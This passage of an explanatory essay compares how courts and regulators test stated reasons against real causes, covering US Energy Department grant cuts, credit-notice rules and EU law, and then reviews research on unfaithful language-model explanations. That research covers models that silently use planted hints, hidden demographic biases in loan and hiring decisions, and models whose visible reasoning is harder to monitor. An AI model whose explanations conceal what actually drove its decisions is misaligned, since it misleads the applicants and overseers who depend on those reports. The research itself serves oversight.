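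The exception is narrow. The Court said that judges can't reject a stated reason just because an official also had unstated reasons or came into office already wanting the policy. It also didn't decide what Ross's real reason was. It is often much easier to show that a stated reason played no real part in a decision than to find the actual reason.

### How the Energy Department chose which grants to end

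In May 2025, the US Department of Energy began reviewing grants it had already awarded. Two lists in the U.S. Department of Justice's brief defending the Energy Department in court, *Defendants’ Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), total 2,342 grants. Officials assessed whether each grant was financially sound, served the national interest and fitted the administration's priorities. They marked 624 for termination and sent the lists to the White House budget office.

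The government shut down on 1 October, when Congress failed to pass a spending bill. Over the next two days, the department announced that it was ending 284 of the 624 grants. All but one were in "blue states", which here means those that voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and have two Democratic senators. The exception was in Canada, according to FactCheck.org's *Wright's Hairsplitting Statements About Canceled Energy Grants in Blue States* (2026).

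| The 624 marked grants | Ended in October 2025 | Not ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In a blue state | 283 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 1 | 340 |

Some grants paid for work in several states, so the rows are slightly simplified. The department's press release gave a total of 321 awards, which a court later corrected to 315.

The government's account of the October decision changed as lawsuits progressed.

| When | Where | Explanation |
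| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Press release | The projects did too little for the nation's energy needs and were poor investments |
| Late 2025 | Early court filing | They were part of a months-long review that ended grants in red and blue states alike |
| Mid-December 2025 | Later filing in the same case | The politics of the grantee's state influenced the selection |
| Late December 2025 | Agreed statement of facts | The state's politics was "a primary reason" |
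| July 2026 | Agreed statement of facts in another case | The selection was "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state" |

The press release may well explain why 624 grants were on the list while some 1,700 others were not. It can't explain why the department ended 284 of the listed grants and spared 340, because all 624 had failed the same review. The failed review is part of the answer if a grantee asks why the department ended her grant rather than keep funding it, but it doesn't explain why the department ended hers rather than the one in Oklahoma.

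The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) describes a group of grants that comes close to a natural counterfactual test. Under a programme to improve data on methane emissions in Appalachia, the department cancelled awards to grantees in California and Illinois but kept substantively identical ones in Oklahoma and Pennsylvania.

The evidence that the review itself was free of politics is weaker. The parties agreed that it didn't consider a state's politics, and more than half of the marked grants were outside blue states. But we would also need to know how many of the other 1,700 or so grants were in blue states. If 900 of all 2,342 grants were, for example, reviewers would have marked 31% of the blue-state grants and 24% of the rest. That difference would be worth investigating, though it might reflect the quality of the projects.

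Some staff had doubts at the time. The Daily Herald's *Trump administration admits to targeting blue states for energy grant cuts* quotes an anonymous Energy Department employee who said that whether a project was in a red or blue state was among the most important factors in what happened to it. He and his colleagues had tried to save some projects by moving the work to states such as Iowa or Georgia. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that politics may have affected more than the final selection.

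### The department's defence

Chris Wright, the Secretary of Energy, has repeatedly denied that politics affected the decisions. He told Congress in April 2026 that his department had evaluated the projects on their merits, and that the choice of when to announce the cancellations was "a timing question". He also said his department hadn't chosen which ones to announce. The parties agree that the White House budget office picked the grants for the October notices, which partly supports his account.

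So the staff who reviewed the grants could truthfully say that they had ignored politics, even though politics decided which grants the government ended. As with the foundation's panel, the people involved can all give accurate reports that together don't accurately explain the outcome.

The timing argument is less convincing. The government conceded in court that a termination isn't final until the grantee receives notice, so the choice of who got a notice determined whose grant ended. According to the Department of Justice's August 2026 brief, the department still hadn't ended the other 340. When FactCheck.org asked whether it had cancelled any grants in red states, the department did not answer directly but said that new leaders had carried out a fresh review and taken "final action".

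*Trump is blocking billions of dollars of grants that would fix the grid* (St. John, 2026) reports that the department also cancelled or stalled money for grid projects outside blue states. That weakens any claim that red states kept all their funding, but it doesn't explain why the October selection followed the election results so closely.

The government's lawyers mostly argued that the politics was lawful. In December 2025, they wrote that partisan politics can stand in for legitimate policy considerations. Law360's *City of Saint Paul, Minnesota et al v. Wright et al* reports that one told the court the president could cancel every discretionary grant for states that had voted against him. In the August 2026 brief, the lawyers compared the cancellations to "pork barrel" spending, in which politicians steer money to favoured places, and argued that using grants as leverage to end a shutdown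 would be a rational basis for the choice.

### How the courts ruled

The grantees could make little use of *Chenery* because the Supreme Court had indicated in 2025 that ordinary administrative-law challenges to cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which mostly hears claims for money. They relied instead on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which limits the government's power to treat similar people differently.

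Everyone agreed that the weakest test under that guarantee, "rational basis" review, applied. Under this test, a distinction is lawful if it is rationally related to a legitimate purpose. The government can defend it on any ground, including one nobody mentioned at the time, so the test is much more lenient than the *Chenery* rule.

On 12 January 2026, Judge Amit Mehta ruled against the government in a case brought by the city of St. Paul and several non-profit groups over seven grants worth $27.6 million. He accepted that matching grants to the department's priorities was a legitimate purpose. But the government had conceded that the seven grants were comparable to ones it had kept, and it could not explain what a state's vote had to do with energy policy. He rejected the comparison with pork-barrel spending because such spending can serve some legitimate local purpose, and because these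 grantees were losing money the government had already awarded them.

Mehta ruled against the government because its decision had no rational basis, not because the press release gave a false impression. He distinguished an earlier ruling that an allegation of pretext can't by itself defeat an otherwise rational decision. He also stressed that political considerations don't automatically make an agency's action unlawful. If the government had found a sensible policy reason for treating blue states differently, it might have won even if that reason hadn't influenced anyone.

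The department disagreed. A spokesman said it had assessed the awards individually and found that they did not meet its standards (quoted in Daly, 2026, *Court says Trump admin illegally blocked billions in clean energy grants*). This defends the review but doesn't address the selection that Mehta had ruled on.

In the same month, Judge Rita Lin in California refused to restore University of California researchers' Energy Department grants while their case, *Thakur v. Trump*, continued. She found too little in the record to show that the terminations were probably unconstitutional, according to Farella's *Thakur v. Trump* (2025), a timeline kept by the researchers' lawyers. Both judges applied the rational basis test to the October terminations, but Mehta had the government's admissions about the grants.

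In June 2026, Mehta restored 11 more grants, which DiGangi (2026) values at $82.1 million in *Judge overturns DOE’s cancellation of $82.1M in clean energy grants*. *Court reinstates DOE grant funding in blue states* (Farah and Marshall, 2026) reports that the government had again agreed that location was the primary reason. The day before the judgment, Wright told a House committee that "No decisions were made on politics", the Daily Herald reported.

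In the St. Paul case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia declined to forbid similar future terminations because the grantees hadn't shown that one was imminent (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *City of Saint Paul, Minnesota v. Wright* listed no appeal as of 22 July 2026, well after the usual 60-day deadline.

The Energy Department part of *Thakur* was still undecided on 22 November 2026, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal that month, but it concerned other agencies, which had ended research grants because of the views the grants seemed to express.

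### What the threat of disclosure achieved

The grantees suspected a political motive from the start, since the White House budget director had posted a list of the affected states. But a list of cancelled grants can't show how the government chose them, because blue states might have had more of the weak projects. To rule that out, the grantees needed the full list of 624. They had a version from a news article, but the government wouldn't confirm that it was genuine.

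That changed because of discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and sworn answers from the other. After ruling against the researchers in January, Lin ordered the government to produce its record and allowed discovery. The government agreed to the statement of facts instead. Miller (2026), in *Department of Energy admits billions of dollars in grants canceled*, quotes a New York Times report that discovery could have forced agencies to hand over more damaging records.

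A party also writes an agreed statement for a purpose, so it shouldn't be treated as a confession. The government was arguing that political selection was lawful, which made admitting to it less damaging. But the admission is still much better evidence than the press release, because it contradicted a cabinet secretary's public statements and the pattern of 283 grants against 340 supports it.

The agreement also meant that nobody outside the government saw the emails. We know which feature officials used to select the grants, but not why. They may have wanted to punish voters, pressure Democrats during the shutdown, or reward their own side.

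The motive could matter legally because the researchers also claimed that the government had retaliated against them for their political associations. The Department of Justice replied that a Democrat's project in a red state had kept its funding, so the grantee's politics made no difference. The outcome depended on the state, but probably not on the grantee's party.

Investigators can also get the documents without a lawsuit. Daly (2026) reports in *Trump administration admits it canceled $7.6 billion in clean energy projects* that the department's internal watchdog opened an investigation in December 2025.

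### Reasons for refusing a loan

US credit law requires accurate reasons in ordinary cases, even when there is no sign of bad faith. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The official commentary says that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must name those factors even if their connection to repayment isn't obvious, so it can't substitute a more sensible-sounding factor for the one that its scoring system used.

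The rule is about causes, but it is loose, because the commentary lets lenders pick the principal reasons by more than one method. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below applicants as a whole.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
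| Income | 20 | 24 | 35 |
| Years at current address | 10 | 22 | 18 |
| Existing debts | 15 | 25 | 27 |
| Total | 45 | 71 | 80 |

Compared with people who barely passed, her largest shortfalls are in years at her address (12 points) and debts (10). Compared with everyone, they are in income (15) and debts (12). A bank that lists two reasons could therefore give either pair in its letter and comply.

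The bank doesn't have to tell her in either letter what would have changed its decision. If she matched, on both factors in the first letter, the applicants who barely passed, she would score 67 and the bank would still refuse her. The bank also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

The rule covers decisions by people as well as by software. When a loan officer decides, the stated reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's file that the officer actually reviewed. Compliance is harder to verify in this case, because the officer may not know which factors mattered most.

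In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main US regulator of consumer lending, said in published guidance that lenders can't avoid the duty to give accurate reasons by using a model too complex for them to understand. It warned that lenders who use approximate explanation methods, of which LIME is an example, must be able to confirm that the results are accurate. The duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on that guidance. The bureau's 2025 proposal to narrow Regulation B left the duty in place and dealt with other matters, such as whether lenders are liable for practices that are neutral on their face but put some groups at a disadvantage.

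An applicant who is refused a loan can't tell whether the reasons in the lender's letter are accurate. She can sue and seek discovery, but few people will do that over one loan. Regulators can examine the lender's records and systems. An examiner with access to the scoring system could run counterfactual tests, changing details of an application to see whether the decision changes.

### Explanations under EU law

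In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

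The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation would report a counterfactual test on her own case, which is more useful to her than a list of factors.

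Dun & Bradstreet objected that the details were trade secrets. The court ruled that a company making this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides what she may see. That body can therefore compare the explanation with the real procedure even if she can't.

The right covers only decisions made solely by automated means, which is its main gap. An earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), narrowed this gap by treating a credit score as itself an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. But the right may not apply to a bank whose staff give real consideration to each file and use the score as one factor among several.

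Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills that gap, because it also covers decisions that people make using an AI system's output. It applies to listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, hiring and access to public benefits. A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't expressly require the explanation to match what drove the decision, though a false one probably wouldn't count as meaningful.

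Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for these high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. The delay applies to the provisions that define high-risk systems, not to Article 86 itself, so the right will probably have little practical effect before that date.

The AI Act also lets a body that protects fundamental rights ask the market regulator to arrange technical testing of a high-risk system if the documents aren't enough to show whether the system has breached those rights. The other laws don't spell out this kind of checking.

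### What each rule could catch

| Rule | What it requires | What it could expose | Access to evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Chenery* | The reason given at the time must justify the decision | Weak reasons, or reasons invented for the lawsuit | The record the agency compiles |
| Bad-faith exception | The stated reason must have played a real part | A contrived reason | Internal documents and testimony, after strong signs of bad faith |
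| Rational basis review | Some legitimate purpose must support the distinction | A distinction that serves no legitimate purpose | Discovery, if the judge allows it |
| US credit notices | The reasons must be the main factors actually used | A missing or false factor | Regulators' examinations, or discovery in a lawsuit |
| GDPR | The explanation must describe the procedure actually applied | An explanation that doesn't match the procedure | Authorities and courts can see trade secrets |
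| AI Act, Article 86 | The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | A missing or meaningless explanation | Documents, and in some cases testing |

If the bank whose language model reacts to postcodes refuses an applicant, and her postcode was a principal reason, US law requires the notice to say so. If the notice left it out, she would need something like the auditor's 1,000 pairs to suspect the omission. In the EU, she could ask how a different postcode would have affected her result, but the answer would come from the bank, and she would have to trust it unless an authority checked it.

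The EU's rules on automated decisions wouldn't help someone whom the foundation's nine members rejected without using software. Her best option in Europe may be the general right to a copy of her personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's written comments on a candidate's exam script are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, she might be able to get the panel's notes about her, though they would contain only what the members chose to write down.

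## Do language models' explanations match what drives their answers?

A language model that decides loan applications can explain a decision before giving it, in its visible reasoning, or afterward, with the application and its own answer in its input. Researchers have checked both kinds of explanation by changing the input and recording how the answer changes.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

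Early tests added a possible influence to a question and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues used misleading cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these cues changed models' answers but didn't appear in their visible reasoning.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers applied the idea to reasoning models, which are trained to write long visible reasoning. They planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time for Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so more detail isn't a sign that an explanation is complete.

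Young tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models (which anyone can download), most from 2025 or early 2026. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young also found that three ways of deciding what counts as an acknowledgement gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 answers, so small differences between studies mean little.

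Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the hint's content. Cornish and Rogers, whom Young cites, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A test that used only harmful hints would have made its reasoning seem very candid.

Many users read only the final answer, which is less informative than the reasoning. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answer texts. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. But part of the gap may come from the method, because the reasoning is usually much longer than the answer and a keyword search can pick up passages that mention a hint only to dismiss it.

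After-the-fact explanations often omit hints as well. Karvonen and colleagues asked two models, without visible reasoning, to explain answers that a hint had changed. In one test, the hint was the user's own opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. Qwen3-8B cited that opinion in 1% of cases, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B never did. In the other test, the hint was a suggested answer to an exam question, for example from a Stanford professor. Qwen3-8B cited it in 9% of cases and Qwen3.5-397B in 38%.

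A cue may reach a model through a document it retrieves rather than the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compares these routes in 15 open-weight models, using cues about what the user would prefer. In all 15, the visible reasoning was less likely to mention a cue that came from a software tool than one in the user's message. It was also less likely to mention a preference that the model had to infer than one stated outright. The tasks were easy enough that the models may not have needed to reason in writing, so the results may not carry over to harder problems. But a bank's model would get much of its information about applicants from files, few of which would say outright what a cue implies.

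### Why developers stopped using the hint test

Newer models are harder to test this way because they mostly ignore planted hints. According to a summary by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 began to ignore them reliably, and Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Anthropic wrote in that model's system card, a published document describing its testing, that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A model that ignores planted hints could still leave other influences out of its explanations, so the change doesn't show that explanations became more accurate.

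Anthropic published system cards for two later releases in 2026, and neither has a section devoted to reasoning faithfulness. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model's responses often include a caveat that it can't introspect reliably. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a related ability, controlling what the visible reasoning contains. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at this, which the company treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. This result is a reason for caution about the model's visible reasoning, but it doesn't measure how often that reasoning is wrong.

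Models also increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well observers can monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

### Biases that nobody planted

A hint test covers only causes that the researcher thought to plant. Arcuschin and colleagues instead look for features of ordinary files that change a model's decisions without appearing in its visible reasoning. They use the same statistical methods that the bank's auditor used on postcodes.

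The method sorts the files into ten groups of similar cases and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 files, without seeing any decisions, and lists features that might affect the outcome. It also writes instructions for adding each feature to a file, removing it, and recognising when an explanation cites it. The method then discards any feature that the tested model already cites in more than 30% of its ordinary decisions. It tests the rest on progressively larger batches of edited files, and drops a feature early if the tested model cites it too often when decisions flip, or if the feature's effect has almost no chance of reaching statistical significance.

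The researchers tested seven models, mostly from 2025: two sizes of Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. The models screened 1,336 CVs for a software job, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The table shows the main effects that were mostly absent from the visible reasoning.

| Task | What raised the acceptance rate | Models affected | Increase (percentage points) |
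| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | Being a woman | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | A name or affiliation suggesting a Black applicant | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Better Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Being a woman | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Belonging to an ethnic minority | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Better English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | A more formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions | Being a woman | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
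| Admissions | Belonging to a racial minority | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

The unmentioned effects of gender all favoured women, and those of race or ethnicity all favoured the minority group. This consistency matters more than any single figure, because about a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. In five runs of the loan test on the smaller Gemma model, the researchers found a gender effect every time and an effect of English proficiency four times.

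The effects are also smaller than the 6 to 12 points that an earlier study found using the same CVs. That study found that writing out reasoning shrinks such biases, and Arcuschin and colleagues note that their smaller effects fit this finding. So writing out reasoning may make decisions less biased even when the reasoning doesn't mention the bias that remains.

In the religion example, one added sentence raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 points, and the visible reasoning shows how a reasonable-sounding factor can conceal an omitted one. In one pair of applications with identical debts and income, Claude treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it rejected one version, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved the other. A reader who saw only one of these explanations would find nothing wrong with it. People did much the same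 in the hiring experiment where they gave education less weight when a woman had more of it.

Unlike the other models, Grok 4.1 Fast often brought up demographics in its visible reasoning. Grok mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary decisions, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. The method found no unmentioned biases in Grok's university admissions decisions, but mostly because Grok mentioned so many of the factors. In admissions, it sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour, which discloses the influence. In loan decisions, it noted the background but called it irrelevant, which the method also counts as a mention.

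Training a model to reason at length doesn't necessarily make its explanations more complete. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size without that training. In loan decisions, the two models had the same number of biases that their explanations didn't mention, although the biases differed.

### The stocking experiment with television shows

Karvonen and colleagues found an unmentioned cause much like the one in the stocking experiment. They gave Qwen3-8B, with its visible reasoning switched on, a user's request to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, every time, and its stated reason was the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

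A random choice of two of the 14 shows would include any given show 14% of the time. So once *Phineas and Ferb* was no longer at the top of the list, its fame gave it no visible advantage, though being last may have hurt its chances. Position clearly mattered more than the reasoning suggests.

Visible reasoning can also leave out a cause without giving a false one. Another user asked the same model for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. In 29 of 30 attempts, it wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson instead. The model planned the story's geopolitics in its visible reasoning, but in 27 of 30 attempts it didn't mention how to portray Wilson. When the researchers replaced his name with an invented one, the peace-seeking character appeared in only 3 of 30 attempts. What the model had learned about the real Wilson was overriding the request, and its reasoning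 gave readers little sign of this.

### Asking a model what would have changed its answer

An applicant rejected by a bank's model may care less about the reasons than about what to change. Suppose the model approves anyone who earns at least £32,000, and it rejects an applicant who earns £30,000. If she asks what income would have been enough, the useful answer is £32,000. An answer of £90,000 is true but doesn't help her much. An answer of £30,500 is false, and she may waste months acting on it.

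Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, studied after-the-fact explanations of this kind. They call an explanation valid if the change it suggests flips the model's decision, and minimal if no smaller change would. To find the smallest change that would work, they built three datasets small enough for a model to decide every possible case. In one, the model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. It covered 80 ages and 24 levels of education, or 1,920 cases. The other two were about house prices and heart disease.

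The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3. After a model decided a case, they asked it to change the details so that it would give the opposite answer. They then gave it the edited case in a new conversation.

| | Asked for a change | Asked for the smallest change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggestions that flipped the decision (income task) | 97% | 36% |
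| Suggestions that were exactly the smallest change needed (all tasks) | 3% | 15% |

When the instructions didn't ask for a small change, the models usually suggested much larger changes than necessary. All of o3's suggestions flipped its decision, but on average they overshot by 16% of the data's range for income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. When asked how a house could be worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of the time o3 suggested the biggest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models tended to suggest changes too small to flip their decisions.

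The researchers tested two benign explanations for these failures. They worded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B to check whether its suggestions failed by chance because the model was inconsistent, and 91% of the failed suggestions failed with every wording. They also tested whether o3 could tell which of two changes was smaller, and it made no mistakes in 1,000 trials.

The researchers read 30 examples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's visible reasoning on the house price task and found that the model never tried to predict its own answer. It discussed the decision as if another model had made it. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised the share of valid suggestions only from 21% to 23%, and many of its predictions seemed wrong.

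This matters for the EU rule on automated decisions, under which a company may be able to comply by telling someone how much a change in her data would have changed the result. A bank that relied on its model's explanation for this information could easily mislead her. Rerunning the model with changed data would be safer and would often take little computation. If only income mattered and there was a single threshold between £0 and £100,000, the bank could locate it to within about £100 in ten reruns by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range. With several interacting factors, the search would take many more reruns.

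Models do better when the change is obvious. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models edit short texts, such as film reviews, to flip their own classifications. Each doubling of model size was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points in the share of edits that worked. The 2025 study had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but the tasks are very different. Changing "terrible" to "great" in a film review would flip almost any model's answer, and someone who knew nothing about the model could have suggested it. Finding the income at which a model's answer changes requires specific knowledge of that model.

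Kalyvas and colleagues also found that an explanation can look more sensible while becoming less accurate, so judging explanations by how sensible they look can favor the worse method. In one version of the test, the model had to name the words that mattered most to its answer before changing them. Its edits were smaller and better matched the words that people had marked as important, but they flipped its answer less reliably.

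*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with answers more directly by estimating how much each feature of the input contributed to the model's answer and to its after-the-fact explanation. The features that influenced the answer often differed from those that influenced the explanation.

### How much explanations help an observer

The most favourable evidence comes from simulatability tests, which measure how much better an observer predicts a model's next decision after reading its explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues ran these tests on 18 models, including leading ones from late 2025 such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, business and moral dilemmas, and five other language models served as observers.

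Every model's explanations raised the observers' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. Inconsistent answers limited how much any explanation could help, but most models' explanations probably fell well short of that limit. Qwen3-32B's explanations achieved 36% of the possible improvement, while the limit was 78%.

These explanations were written for a user. The researchers randomly varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so the main result combines both kinds and isn't specific to after-the-fact explanations. They reached the same conclusion when they gave observers the models' visible reasoning instead.

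*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that asking a model for an explanation can change how accurately it answers. A test that asks for explanations therefore measures how well they fit the decisions the model makes when asked to explain them, which may differ from those it would make otherwise.

A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answer by a model from a different family, even when the other model was stronger. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families. The advantage was smallest for Gemma 3, at 1.7 percentage points. But the Gemma models don't produce visible reasoning, so their advantage can't come from having read their own reasoning.

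Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about its own workings that an observer of its behaviour lacks. They acknowledge that the model may instead have learned about its own habits during training. The same doubt arose about people who reported how they chose homes, since they could have relied on what they already knew about their tastes.

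### When explanations mislead every observer

Explanations that help on average can still be badly wrong in particular cases. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model.

| Model | Highly misleading explanations |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 15.1% |
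| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.8% |

In the dilemma about the car, for example, GPT-5.2 cited a principle of not taking active measures. An observer who believed this would have expected it to let the car go straight on after the men and women swapped places, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Neither of its explanations mentioned gender, the only thing that had changed.

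Moral dilemmas were the hardest subject to explain, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. The researchers think explanations were misleading mostly because the models had trouble describing how they used the features most relevant to the task. Hidden prejudice doesn't seem to be the main cause. When the models predicted people's incomes, explanations were more likely to mislead if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age.

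Karvonen and colleagues' results were much less favourable. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B didn't help any of five observers, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Neither Qwen model had been specially trained to explain itself, so a failure of such training can't account for the result. The cases came from ordinary conversations, rather than being patients or employees described by a short list of features. Another model had picked them because the behaviour was unexpected, so the obvious explanation was more likely to be wrong.

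Research on people shows a similar contrast. People were fairly accurate about how they had weighed a home's features when these were listed in a table, but shoppers didn't know that the position of the stockings had affected their choices. Nisbett and Wilson had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, much as Karvonen and colleagues picked surprising behaviour. In both cases, the choice of test strongly affected how accurate the explanations looked.

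### How a helpful explanation can leave out a decisive factor

The same model could produce both the encouraging and the worrying results. Suppose the bank's model decides mainly on income and debt, and its explanations describe this accurately but never mention postcodes, which change about 4% of its decisions.

Suppose a simulatability test uses 1,000 pairs of applications. The postcode differs in 100 of them and changes the decision in about four. If the explanations leave out the postcode, an observer who trusts them will get those four wrong. If the explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.30 (9 of a possible 30 points). With those four also correct, accuracy would have been 79.4% and the gain 0.31. The omission barely affects the score, although changing the postcode changes the decision for about 40 of every 1,000 applicants.

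Finding an unmentioned bias doesn't show that most of a model's explanations are false. The sentence about religion didn't change most of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions on loan applications. When the model cited debt in its reasoning for one of those unchanged decisions, debt may well have been the reason.

A good average score can't rule out that a model uses a particular feature. Mayne and colleagues similarly say their own measure may not give enough assurance where the worst case matters. A regulator who needs to know whether religion affects loan decisions would still have to change the religion in the files and run them through the model again.

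## Can looking inside a model show why it decided as it did?

Changing the religion in a loan application and rerunning the model shows whether religion affects the decision, but not how. To find out how, researchers can examine the numbers the model computes between reading the application and answering.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Inside the model, they instead found one set of calculations that estimated the answer at around 92, and another that worked out only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95.

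Both methods give the right answer, so checking the answer couldn't have exposed the false explanation. The researchers point out that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations people have written, but learns to do sums by developing whatever internal methods work. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain their choices using shared theories about why anyone would make them.

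### Reading and changing activations

A language model turns each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which does more arithmetic on them. The numbers produced for a particular input are called activations, and anything in a loan application that affects the decision has to do so through them. Researchers who have a copy of the model can record the activations. They can also stop the calculation partway, overwrite some of the activations and let the model finish. This is a counterfactual test of whether changing an intermediate step changes the decision.

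One way to investigate why a model gave an answer is to switch off one of its components by setting the component's activations to zero or to their average value. If the answer changes, the component mattered. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that models often have several pathways that can do the same job, so a component may have mattered even if the answer stays the same. The same problem arises with the grant application that had both a large budget and weak methods. If either was enough for rejection, fixing only one wouldn't change the decision.

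Researchers can also use activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. The bank's auditor could run an application with a postcode from a rich area, run it again with one from a poor area, and copy one component's activations from the first run into the second. If the decision changes from rejection to approval, that component seems to carry important information about the difference between the two versions.

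A third method is to find a direction that encodes a factor. Suppose a layer holds only two numbers for each application. They average (6, 8) for applications with rich postcodes and (2, 5) for those with poor ones. The difference is (4, 3), or (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to a length of 1. An application's position along this direction is 0.8 times its first number plus 0.6 times its second, so the rich average is at 9.6 and the poor average at 4.6. To erase the direction, the auditor multiplies each application's position by (0.8, 0.6) and subtracts the result from its original numbers. The two averages are then the same, (−1.68, 2.24). If the model's decisions change when it continues from the edited numbers, the direction may be part of the cause.

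### How much a trace covers

A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trained a replacement for part of each layer, using 30 million "features" of which only a few hundred are active at a time. Many features correspond to recognisable ideas, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones and kept the strongest links, producing a map from the question to the answer.

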